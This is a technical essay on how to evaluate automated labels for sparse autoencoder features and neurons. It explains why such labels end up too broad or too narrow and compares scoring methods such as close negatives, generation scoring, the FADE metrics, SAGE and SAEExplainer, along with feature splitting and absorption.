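| Silent texts with "stop", out of 20 | A: covers 1,000 texts | B: covers 60 | C: covers 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (random, on average) | 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Whoever assembles the test therefore decides how heavily it penalises labels that are too broad. The broad label wins with fewer than eight "stop" texts, but with 19 or 20 it loses even to a label that misses nine tenths of what the feature does. A team that chose labels only by their scores on close negatives would end up with labels that are too narrow.

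### Weighting by natural frequency

A test can include many close negatives without this distortion if each text is weighted by the number of texts it represents. Suppose a test has 50 firing texts, 20 silent texts with "stop" and 20 silent texts without it. If the collection contains 100, 900 and 99,000 texts of these kinds, the weights are 2, 45 and 4,950.

Label A covers all 50 firing texts and all 20 silent "stop" texts. After weighting, these represent 100 correct texts and 900 wrong ones, so the label's precision is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18. Label C covers an average of five firing texts, which represent ten, and its F1 is also 0.18. Label B has an F1 of 0.75. These scores match those for the whole collection, and the test required only 40 silent texts instead of the roughly 1,100 needed in a random sample.

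Weighting corrects for how the examples were sampled, but balanced accuracy still barely penalises a broad label for a rare feature. Label A's weighted balanced accuracy would again be 0.995, its true value on the collection. Weighting therefore has to be combined with a measure like F1 or correlation, which does penalise these labels.

Weighting also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer wrongly outputs "yes" for 1% of the silent texts without "stop", that is 990 texts in the collection, almost ten times as many as the feature fires on. Labels A and B would then both have an F1 of about 0.10, and the large difference between them would disappear. In the small test above, a single mistake of this kind would count as 4,950 texts and reduce label B's F1 from 0.75 to 0.02.

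Evaluators can avoid this by reporting results on random and close negatives separately. Readers can then see whether a label fails on ordinary text or only on close negatives, and can weight the two results to suit their own purpose. For example, label A would do worse on bus timetables than on general web text, since far more of the timetables would contain "stop" without the feature firing.

### Negatives from similar features

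The weights can be used only after someone has found the close negatives. A word search is enough to find them for "stop", but a dictionary with 100,000 features needs a method that works without anyone thinking about each feature.

EleutherAI proposed using the dictionary to find counterexamples, since features with similar decoder directions often respond to related text. This is partly because of feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A large dictionary might have one feature for "don't stop", another for bus stops and a third for orders to halt. Label A mistakenly covers the texts that activate the second or third.

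Paulo and colleagues made the same proposal and explained in an appendix why random negatives aren't enough. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random sample is unlikely to contain the activating token in any other setting. It therefore can't show whether the feature responds to that token only in a particular context or wherever it occurs. In the main text, they describe detection as measuring both precision and recall. That is true in principle, but detection provides little information about precision when every negative is random.

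A program collects the negatives by computing the cosine similarity between the target's decoder direction and every other feature's, picking the nearest features, and gathering texts that activate them. It must also discard any of these texts that activate the target. Suppose a neighbouring feature fires on "stop" after any negative word, including "never". Many of its texts would also activate the "don't stop" feature. If they stayed in the test as negatives, a scorer with a perfect label would classify them as activating the target and be marked wrong. EleutherAI acknowledged that its first version of this method did not fully account for features that fire together, and left the results out of its main findings.

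This method takes little extra work, because the decoder directions and the record of activations already exist. The record also shows how many texts activate a neighbour but not the target, which is needed to calculate the weights. But the method only finds near misses that activate some other feature. For example, if no feature in the dictionary responds to bus stops, the test may not include any.

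The neighbours also depend on chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan) trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. In the five models where the problem it studies was worst, only 47% to 63% of features had a close match in another run. A label could therefore be tested against different neighbours in two dictionaries, even if its feature appeared in both.

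### Negatives from similar sentences

Researchers can also compare the texts themselves with an embedding model, which gives passages with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. EleutherAI's labelling library, Delphi, embeds activating and silent passages with a small model, then searches for the silent ones closest to the activating ones, according to its documentation. Users have to select this option.

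Selecting it also adds silent passages to the explainer's prompt, alongside the activating ones. The documentation's example allows up to five silent passages and 15 activating ones. An ordinary prompt contains little evidence against a broad label, and the silent passages add some. If "won't stop" activates the feature and "the next bus stop" doesn't, the prompt shows that "stop" alone is too broad a label.

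Five negatives could also mislead the explainer. If all five were in the past tense, it might add "in the present tense" to a label that doesn't need it. Testing on the same five would make this worse, because a label written to exclude those passages will reject them. The test needs new negatives to check precision and varied activating passages to check that the label hasn't become too narrow.

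Ma and colleagues select negative sentences by similarity, so that a label that is too broad has more chances to fail. They also write labels in a new way. Each label has a structured format made up of components, and their explainer revises it repeatedly, following a tree of possible revisions.

With such a format, the label for a feature about chess and knitting could have one component for each instead of widening to "hobbies". An explainer could then narrow the chess component without changing the other. A tree can also keep a broader and a narrower version of a label as separate branches until there is enough evidence to choose between them.

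Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer both improved the labels, and that their close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. The biases are what we would expect from the "stop" example. It is harder to tell what the improvement means for breadth, because a label can score better on close negatives just by becoming narrower, as label C did against label A. Reporting precision and recall separately would show whether a revised label fits its feature better or is only narrower.

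Embeddings are better at finding some near misses than others. Suppose a feature fires on "return" only in legal contracts. The sentences most similar to its activating passages will mostly be other contract clauses, many of them without "return". These would show that the label "legal contracts" is too broad because it omits the word, but would do little to show that the label "return" is too broad because it omits the context. A scorer using the label "return" would correctly reject every clause without the word.

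Paulo and Belrose (2025) found the same limitation when they used embeddings for scoring in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They describe the method's main weakness as low sensitivity to the activating token. An embedding summarises the whole passage, and one token contributes little to it.

This method requires embedding a large pool of passages that don't activate the feature, although Delphi uses a small embedding model and can store the results for later runs. Researchers can apply weighting if they count how many passages in the pool are as similar to the activating ones as the chosen negatives are.

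### Keeping the word and changing the context

To show that the label "return" is too broad, a test needs passages that contain the word outside contracts. The simplest way to find them is to search the collection for the activating token and keep the passages in which the feature doesn't activate. This needs no other model and gives an exact count for the weights, but it doesn't work for features that respond to a tone or a topic, since no particular token identifies their near misses.

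EleutherAI suggested making counterexamples by editing passages that activate a feature. One edit replaces the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, which tests whether the label covers too many words. The other has a language model write new text around the token, which tests whether the label gives context too much or too little weight. After each edit, the researcher has to rerun the passage through the original model to check whether the feature still fires.

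The proposal was a response to a problem with fuzzing. In EleutherAI's version, 50 passages per feature had the right tokens marked and 20 had random wrong tokens marked. The scorer rejected almost none of the wrongly marked passages, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard. If a scorer accepts the negatives whatever the label is, researchers can't use them to test the label's breadth. Researchers should therefore check that a scorer can reject easy negatives before giving it hard ones.

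Researchers can also insert a feature's usual tokens into unrelated text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* with features that seemed to respond to reasoning. If such a feature fires on text that contains the tokens but no reasoning, the label "reasoning" is too narrow. The team then had a language model look for further counterexamples, including versions of strongly activating reasoning passages that no longer activated the feature. These versions show that the label is also too broad.

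The published version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. Random negatives would have been unlikely to reveal this, because if certain words are common in reasoning and rare elsewhere, a feature for those words looks like a feature for reasoning until someone tests the words and the reasoning separately.

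Language models can also write close negatives from scratch. In 2024 EleutherAI considered this difficult because the models of the time were not good at writing text that almost contains a concept. Later systems have still relied on model-written tests. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes several labels for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises the labels based on the results.

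A written counterexample can be about any situation the writer thinks of, including ones too rare to appear in a collection. But it has no natural frequency, so it can't be weighted. If twenty written texts fit a label without activating the feature, the label's precision is below 1, but such texts could make up half of what the label covers or a millionth of it.

Scoring a negative costs the same whatever its source. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that judging five passages for each of a million features would cost $125 with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring 20 close negatives per feature would therefore have cost about $500 or $10,000, roughly three times the estimated $160 or $3,400 for writing the labels.

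Close negatives also produce noisier answers than random ones. Many of them lie near the edge of the label's category, where McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people disagree with each other and change their minds. A scorer may have the same difficulty, in which case even a correct label should lose some marks. A low score on close negatives is therefore stronger evidence against a label when a rival label for the same feature does better on the same passages.

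### Tests that use no label

Paulo and Belrose left the label out of the test. They wanted to measure how interpretable a feature is without measuring how well an explainer had described it. In their main test, intruder detection, an evaluator sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and one, the intruder, doesn't activate it. Paulo and Belrose mark the activating tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is how often the evaluator finds the intruder.

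They used SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and did the human version of the test themselves. On 56 features they found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.84. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, so the test depends on a capable evaluator.

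An intruder test uses no label, so it can't reward a broad one, but the choice of intruders raises the same question as the choice of negatives. Paulo and Belrose drew intruders from texts that activate other features but not the one being tested. Their SAEs keep 32 features active on every token, so nearly any text that doesn't activate the tested feature qualifies, and the intruders are close to random text.

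For the "don't stop" feature, fewer than 1% of random intruders would contain "stop". An evaluator could find nearly every intruder by looking for the passage without "stop", and never notice that "don't" or "won't" comes before "stop" in the other four. The feature would deserve its excellent score because its passages clearly have something in common, but the score wouldn't show that the evaluator had understood how narrow the feature is.

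Using only intruders that contain "stop" would not be enough to fix this, because the markers would still reveal the intruder. If one of the intruder's 32 tokens is marked at random, it will be "stop" only about 3% of the time. The rest of the time, the intruder will be the only passage with some other word marked. A test of whether people can see the narrower pattern would have to mark "stop" in all five passages.

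Their other test, example embedding scoring, replaces the evaluator with an embedding model of 22 million parameters. It takes one activating passage, q₊, and measures how much more similar it is to other activating passages, E₊, than to silent ones, E₋:

Δ₊ = average similarity of q₊ to E₊ − average similarity of q₊ to E₋

It does the reverse for a silent passage and combines many such comparisons into an AUC. This is very fast, but the scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human results on intruder detection. The silent passages are random here too. Replacing them with close negatives from Delphi's search would make the test almost meaningless, because Delphi's documentation uses the same embedding model to find them. The search would pick the silent passages that this model has most trouble separating from the activating ones, so the score would fall whether or not a person could tell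 them apart.

Paulo and Belrose also ran intruder detection with a much closer distractor. All five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, nobody should be able to pick out the intruder. Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. When the four were weak and the intruder was strong, its accuracy fell to about 13%, which is worse than guessing.

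Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning. Typicality may explain the lopsided result. Strong passages may share a specific pattern, so a weak one stands out among them. Weak passages may have less in common, so a strong one could look like the best example of what they share, and an evaluator would be least likely to pick it as the intruder. If so, a label written from the strongest passages and tested on equally strong ones would miss this variation, however close the negatives were.

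## Testing a label on newly written inputs and by changing the feature

In generation scoring, a language model receives only the label and writes new texts that fit it. Researchers run these texts through the original network and count how many activate the feature. Because the texts are a sample of what the label covers, the score estimates the label's precision.

Broad labels score poorly on this test. Suppose the feature fires on 100 of the 1,000 texts in the collection that contain the word "stop", which is label A. If a writer given this label uses the word in the same mix of ways as those texts, only one in ten of the written texts would activate the feature, so label A would score 0.10. The other nine in ten would be close negatives, so there is no need to search for them separately.

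Narrow labels pass this test easily because the test leaves out the firing texts they don't cover. Given label B, "'stop' after 'don't'", the writer would produce only texts that activate the feature, so the label would score 1. Label C would also score 1, even though it covers just 10 of the 100 firing texts.

A broad label can also pass if the writer keeps to typical cases. Given "furniture", a writer might describe chairs and sofas far more often than vases. If the feature fires only on chairs and sofas, the label would score well despite being too broad. This is an inference from the research on typicality, but texts written for a test do seem to vary less than real ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini imitate passages that activate a feature. Two imitations for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9%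 of the time, compared with 18.0% for two real passages.

### Why a written set is always incomplete

Evaluators usually compare the newly written texts with passages from an ordinary dataset. They mark all the written texts as fitting the label and all the dataset passages as not fitting it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the dataset passages also fit, so some fitting passages are always marked wrongly. The resulting marks resemble the altered labels in their Missing Labels Test.

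Suppose a writer is given the correct label, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", and produces 15 texts that all activate the feature. Another 100 texts in the collection also fit the label and activate the feature, but the evaluator has marked them as not fitting. Recall is then 15/115, or 0.13, even though the label is correct.

Evaluators avoid this result by using measures that missing entries barely affect, such as mean activation difference and inverse AUC. Both favor narrow labels. Inverse AUC is the chance that the feature is more active on a newly written text than on one from the dataset, with ties counting as half. It would be 0.9995 for both the correct label and label C.

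Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on newly written texts and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did. If the newly written texts are representative, labels A, B and C would each get the same F1 as they would over the whole collection. Another remedy is to have a model judge whether each passage in the dataset fits the label. This fills in the missing entries but takes many more judgements.

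### The four measures in *FADE*

*FADE* scores each label on newly written text, on existing text, and on how changing the feature affects what the model writes. Its experiments cover 1,000 features from each model or SAE and usually use GPT-4o mini for both writing and judging.

Clarity is a form of generation scoring. The writer produces texts from the label in 15 requests, and the test compares them with sentences from the Pile:

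Clarity = |2 × P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here a_c is the feature's activation on a text written for the label, a_n is its activation on an ordinary sentence, and P is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. The absolute value allows neurons that represent a concept through negative activations to score high too. An SAE feature has zero activation on most text, so many pairs tie at zero. If each tie counts as half, clarity is close to the share of written texts that activate the feature. The published formula counts ties as zero, so a label whose texts never activate the feature would get a perfect score.

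Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing sentences. The judge rates 500 of them per feature, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from the rest of the range. A sentence gets 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The test discards the 1s and compares the 2s with the 0s.

Purity uses the same ratings but ranks the sentences from the strongest activation to the weakest:

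Purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

At each cutoff j, pⱼ is the share of sentences above the cutoff that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept sentences above it. A label that is too narrow lowers p, because sentences outside the label also activate the feature strongly. A label that is too broad leaves many concept sentences at the bottom of the ranking, where p is low. Either error can therefore lower purity.

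Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by seven factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues 50 passages, and the judge counts the continuations that express the concept:

Faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share that express it when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any factor. If these are 10% and 40%, faithfulness is 0.33.

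The first three measures give quite different results for the two "stop" labels. The calculation below assumes that every activation is 0 or 1, ties count as half, and the writer uses "stop" the way the texts in the collection do. A sample of 500 would then contain about 52 texts on which the feature fires and about four others that contain "stop".

| Measure | A: "stop" | B: "stop" after "don't" |
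|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Responsiveness | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Purity on the sample | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Purity on the whole collection | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Clarity detects the broad label. Purity detects the narrow one, and would also detect the broad one if the sample contained fewer strong activations.

A real feature in *FADE* shows the same pattern as label A. It fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Texts written from the label did not activate it strongly, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. The passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain "belt", and ordinary sentences rarely mention belts, so tests on existing text were unlikely to show that the label was too broad.

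Two other features in *FADE* had low purity, one because its label captured its main concept but missed its other meanings, and the other because its label was too broad.

This ambiguity affects one of the main findings of *FADE*. The paper examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer that wrote them had been trained by other researchers on labels with high simulation scores. The tenth of the labels with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and worse purity. A high simulation score therefore didn't indicate that a neuron's strong activations matched its label, but the result doesn't show whether the labels were too broad or too narrow.

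The results for SAEs suggest more clearly that labels are too broad. Many SAE features, like the "belt" feature, had low clarity but moderate or high responsiveness and purity. For Neuronpedia's labels, clarity fell from 0.43 in a dictionary of 16,000 features to 0.29 in one of 65,000, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. This pattern would occur if features became more specific but their labels did not.

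The judge, GPT-4o mini, adds some uncertainty. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences where GPT-4o rated the concept absent and 79% of those where GPT-4o rated it clearly present, but on only 45% of the partial cases. Discarding the partial cases makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes the borderline sentences, where a label that is slightly too broad or too narrow is most likely to fail.

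### Features that ignore similar texts

A low generation score can come from the feature rather than the label. A feature may fire on some texts but not on others that look just like them, and no short label could then be precise. Tian and colleagues measured this without using a label. Their measure, feature sensitivity, is the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples.

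Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

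The main experiment used an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They excluded features with too few examples in two million tokens of text and those that often stopped firing when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. The study therefore left out most rare features and those that depend on long contexts, both of which are hard to label at the right breadth.

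Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so a feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would still have about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, and some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. The same feature would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so chance can't easily explain the 23.

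Human annotators checked whether the newly written texts were fair tests. They compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, and rated 79% of the texts indistinguishable from the passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of real activating passages. But if a feature fires on a narrow pattern that both the writer and the annotators overlook, it will appear to have poor sensitivity even though a more specific label would have described it well.

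Feature absorption is one known cause of poor sensitivity. An SAE may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training penalises it for using many features at once, so the mathematics feature may not activate when the algebra feature does. The label "mathematics" is then too broad, and the correct one would be "mathematics except algebra". An explainer that reads only activating passages has no evidence for that exception.

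Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to a million features, and wider SAEs also did worse across seven SAE types. The SAEs compared in *FADE* belong to the same family, though to a different layer. Part of the drop in clarity that *FADE* found may therefore come from features that fire less reliably, rather than from labels that are too broad.

### Explainers that test and revise their labels

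Several recent systems correct draft labels by measuring the feature's activation on new text. *SAGE* starts with the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and has GPT-5 propose four labels. For each label, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right, and the system measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or keeps it and tries another text. This process changed the label about negative contractions with "n't" to one about "can't".

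The evaluation covered ten features from each of twelve layers, four in each of three models. On average, generative accuracy, a form of generation scoring, rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activations on held-out text, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. GPT-5 also wrote the Neuronpedia labels used for comparison, so the improvement comes from the procedure and not from a better explainer.

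The rise in predictive accuracy suggests that the revised labels didn't gain precision only by giving up recall. But the gain was about four times as large on the test that can't detect a narrow label. The procedure has the same limitation because its test texts come from the labels under consideration. If none of the four initial labels covers a weak second meaning, later rounds are unlikely to find it.

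*SAEExplainer* goes further and trains an explainer on the activations themselves. The explainer receives a feature's decoder direction, learns the basic task from Neuronpedia labels, and then proposes several labels for each new feature. Another model writes texts from every label, and the label's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

s(label) = max over texts t of a_t

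Two rounds of training then teach the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring label to a plausible one with a clearly lower score.

Scoring a label by the highest activation among the written texts, instead of by the share of texts that activate the feature, makes the test more lenient towards broad labels. If one in ten texts written from the label "stop" activates the feature, a set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one that does, and the label can earn the full reward. The same reward favours labels that name a feature's strongest triggers. For the feature that Neuronpedia had linked to web development, the trained explainer's Dart label mentions "dart:core", a Flutter file, "Zone", "async" and "Future". A written text with all these terms reached an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. Neither the label nor any score based on texts written from it can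 show whether ordinary Dart code without those terms activates the feature.

*SAEExplainer* reports generative accuracy of 27% to 58% for its labels across six combinations of model and layer, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. A stronger explainer can provide much of the same gain, since *SAEExplainer*'s labels led the better of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels by only 3 to 9 percentage points. *SAEExplainer* also reports a score for how well labels capture activating inputs, which on one layer was 84% for its labels and 86% for those by GPT-5 and Claude.

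Goodfire, an interpretability company, used research agents to describe neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report three main results, as part of a wider argument that neurons are cleaner than researchers had assumed:

- A judge with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
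- Texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- When the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions.

The 95% figure doesn't rule out labels that are much too broad, since label A would score 99.5% against random text. The record activations show that a description includes a neuron's strongest trigger, but a description can do that and still be too narrow. The repair test is more informative because it weights each mistake by its effect on the model. A description that leaves out a frequent and important trigger should do badly. One that is too broad should also do badly if the test includes passages where the simulation predicts activity but the neuron is inactive, though a test limited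 to strong activations would contain few such passages.

*NeuronScope* (2026) handles narrowness differently. It divides the passages that activate a neuron into groups, one for each concept, and looks for the label that best predicts activations in each group. For a neuron that fires on chess and knitting, each label can be narrow without lowering their combined recall. This works only if the passages include every concept the neuron responds to, so it still depends on how researchers sampled them.

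### A manual check of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a labeling agent that could write test texts, sample weak activations and change a feature while the model was writing. When the agent's labels were wrong, they tended to be too specific, while those from the standard Delphi pipeline tended to be vaguely correct but broad.

They built it after checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B by hand. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, have clear limits, survive difficult cases, stay short and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels failed:

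| Reason for failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature was about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

Breadth therefore accounted for at least 14% of this sample, though the summary doesn't divide the seven by direction. The audit covers one layer, one explainer (Claude Haiku 4.5) and a demanding standard, so the 38% failure rate may not hold for other dictionaries. Parkhamchuk and Payne connect the breadth failures to feature sensitivity, but they incorrectly cite Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. In that study, only 6% of the highly interpretable features fired on half or fewer of the new texts.

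Writing counterexamples helped the agent with individual features. In one case, its sentences about music videos did not activate the feature, which showed that the feature responded to recorded evidence and not to the word "video". But the agent's average score over 27 features was 82%, slightly below Delphi's 84%. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000.

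Labels written by human experts did much worse on the same scores. The experts tested prompts and steered the model before writing their labels, but the labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For example, one feature fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered all three phrases, scored 59%.

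Delphi's label is too narrow, but judging by its score, the other two phrases were probably rare in the test. If half of the test passages activated the feature and the scorer made no mistakes on the rest, "so far" must have covered 95% of the activating ones. Adding the other phrases could have raised the score by only 2.5 points. The expert's label lowered the score by much more than that, probably because it specified the exact token in each phrase and the scorer misapplied it. A system that revises labels to improve detection scores would therefore keep "so far", and Parkhamchuk and Payne found that their agent's labels drifted towards Delphi's style.

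The experts also tried to explain weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones. This made their labels more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. Even the best available label did worse on features with varied triggers. It averaged 92% on features where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 77% where no token accounted for as much as a tenth.

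### Narrow inputs and broad effects

The audit also found seven features that are easier to explain by what they make the model write. One expert concluded that a feature predicts that the next word will relate to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The agent could have tested such effects by steering (raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model writes), but it rarely did because steering didn't improve its scores.

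Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based labels, which describe the inputs that produce a high activation, from output-based labels, which describe how changing the activation changes the output. They suggest that an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with different labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that labels based on activating inputs often miss what a feature does to the output. Huang and colleagues had earlier intervened on GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even high-scoring labels had little causal effect.

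A neuron's input-based and output-based labels can differ greatly in breadth. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the neuron's automated input-based label doesn't mention John, but its effect is narrow. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so a neuron that looks hard to label from its inputs may have a simple output-based label.

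A feature with narrow inputs can also have broad effects. Suppose a feature fires only on "Dear Sir or Madam" and makes the rest of the letter formal. The input label "the greeting 'Dear Sir or Madam'" has perfect precision and recall, but switching the feature off would change the rest of the letter. "Formal style" describes this effect correctly but would be much too broad as an input label, because almost no formal writing activates the feature.

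A simple way to write an output-based label is to multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The ten words that the feature promotes most then serve as the label. *FADE* compared such word lists with labels from the inputs:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
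| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| *FADE*'s explainer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Promoted words | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The word lists described the output best but had the lowest clarity and responsiveness. *FADE* reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues obtained more accurate labels by combining both kinds of evidence.

Steering tests can also fail to show which label has the right breadth. Suppose 10% of a model's continuations mention dogs and 30% mention any animal when a feature is set to zero. Steering then replaces a random fifth of all continuations with text about dogs. Dogs now appear in 28% and animals in 44%, so faithfulness is 0.2 for both "dog" and "animal", even though all the added text is about dogs.

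The strength of the steering also matters. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that factors of about 2 to 3 worked best and that higher ones produced gibberish. *FADE* uses factors of up to 50 and doesn't check whether the text still makes sense. Strong steering may therefore produce effects that a feature never has in ordinary use.

Researchers can avoid relying on a single label by choosing units based on both their inputs and their outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated labels and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

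## Checking that a label separates a feature from similar ones

A label can fit every input on which a feature fires and also fit a dozen other features in the same dictionary. This becomes more likely as dictionaries grow and their features get narrower. Evaluators therefore also need to test whether a reader could use the label to tell the feature from similar ones.

### How one feature becomes eleven

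*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an example of feature splitting in SAEs of three sizes, which researchers at Anthropic trained on the same model in 2024. The SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million had two, and the SAE with 34 million had eleven.

Suppose the label "San Francisco" exactly matched the single feature, and the eleven later features each fire on a separate, equal share of the same texts. The label still has perfect recall for each of them, but its precision drops from 1 to 1/11, or about 0.09.

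Families of similar features also appear within a single dictionary. The same study found five features in one layer that all broadly refer to coffee. The researchers ran phrases typical of each feature through all five to see how much they overlap. Fully separate features would respond only to their own phrases, though the researchers expected some overlap. Other features are too narrow for any common noun to describe. Meng and colleagues describe one that fires on "gu" at the start of otherwise unrelated words, such as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume".

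Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splits among features that detect the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for the letter L, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that start with a capital "L". They limited a simple classifier to k features and counted an additional feature as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second feature clearly helped for L but made little difference for N.

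Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of split a problem, since both features are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful. But the labels have to reflect the split. "Words starting with L" is too broad for either feature because it fits both, while "words starting with a capital L" fits only one.

Some similar features are duplicates rather than the result of splitting. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compare the number of features in a dictionary with the number of concepts that would suit the layer. With too few features, the dictionary misses some concepts or uses one feature for several. With too many, the extra features never fire or duplicate others. Zhang and Wang detect duplicates by comparing decoder directions, so the result doesn't depend on labels. Duplicates should share a label, unlike features that have split.

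### How a general feature gets gaps

When a feature splits in two, a more detailed label can describe each half. Absorption, which can stop a mathematics feature from activating on algebra, is harder to describe in a label. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term, showed how the training penalty on active features causes absorption.

Chanin and colleagues used artificial activations built from four known features. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of the activations and the other three in 5% each. Each feature added its own direction, at right angles to the others. An SAE with four units recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as the word "short" occurs only among words that start with S, and changed nothing else.

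| What the activation contains | Units that should fire | Units that fired after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | Unit 0 | Unit 0 |
| Features 0 and 1 | Units 0 and 1 | Unit 1 only |

Unit 1 could represent both features 0 and 1 because its decoder direction had become a mixture of the two. The reconstruction was still perfect, and the penalty was smaller. If every decoder direction has length 1, two units with activations of 1 add 2 to the standard penalty. A single unit whose direction is midway between theirs needs an activation of √2, which adds about 1.41.

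Unit 0 now fires on 20% of the activations, although feature 0 occurs in 25%. The label "feature 0" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.80. An exact label would be "feature 0, except where feature 1 occurs".

The same thing happens in real models. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ended in lines such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the model's activations. They then found the SAE feature closest to each letter's probe. One feature in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but in a sample prompt it fired on every S word except "short".

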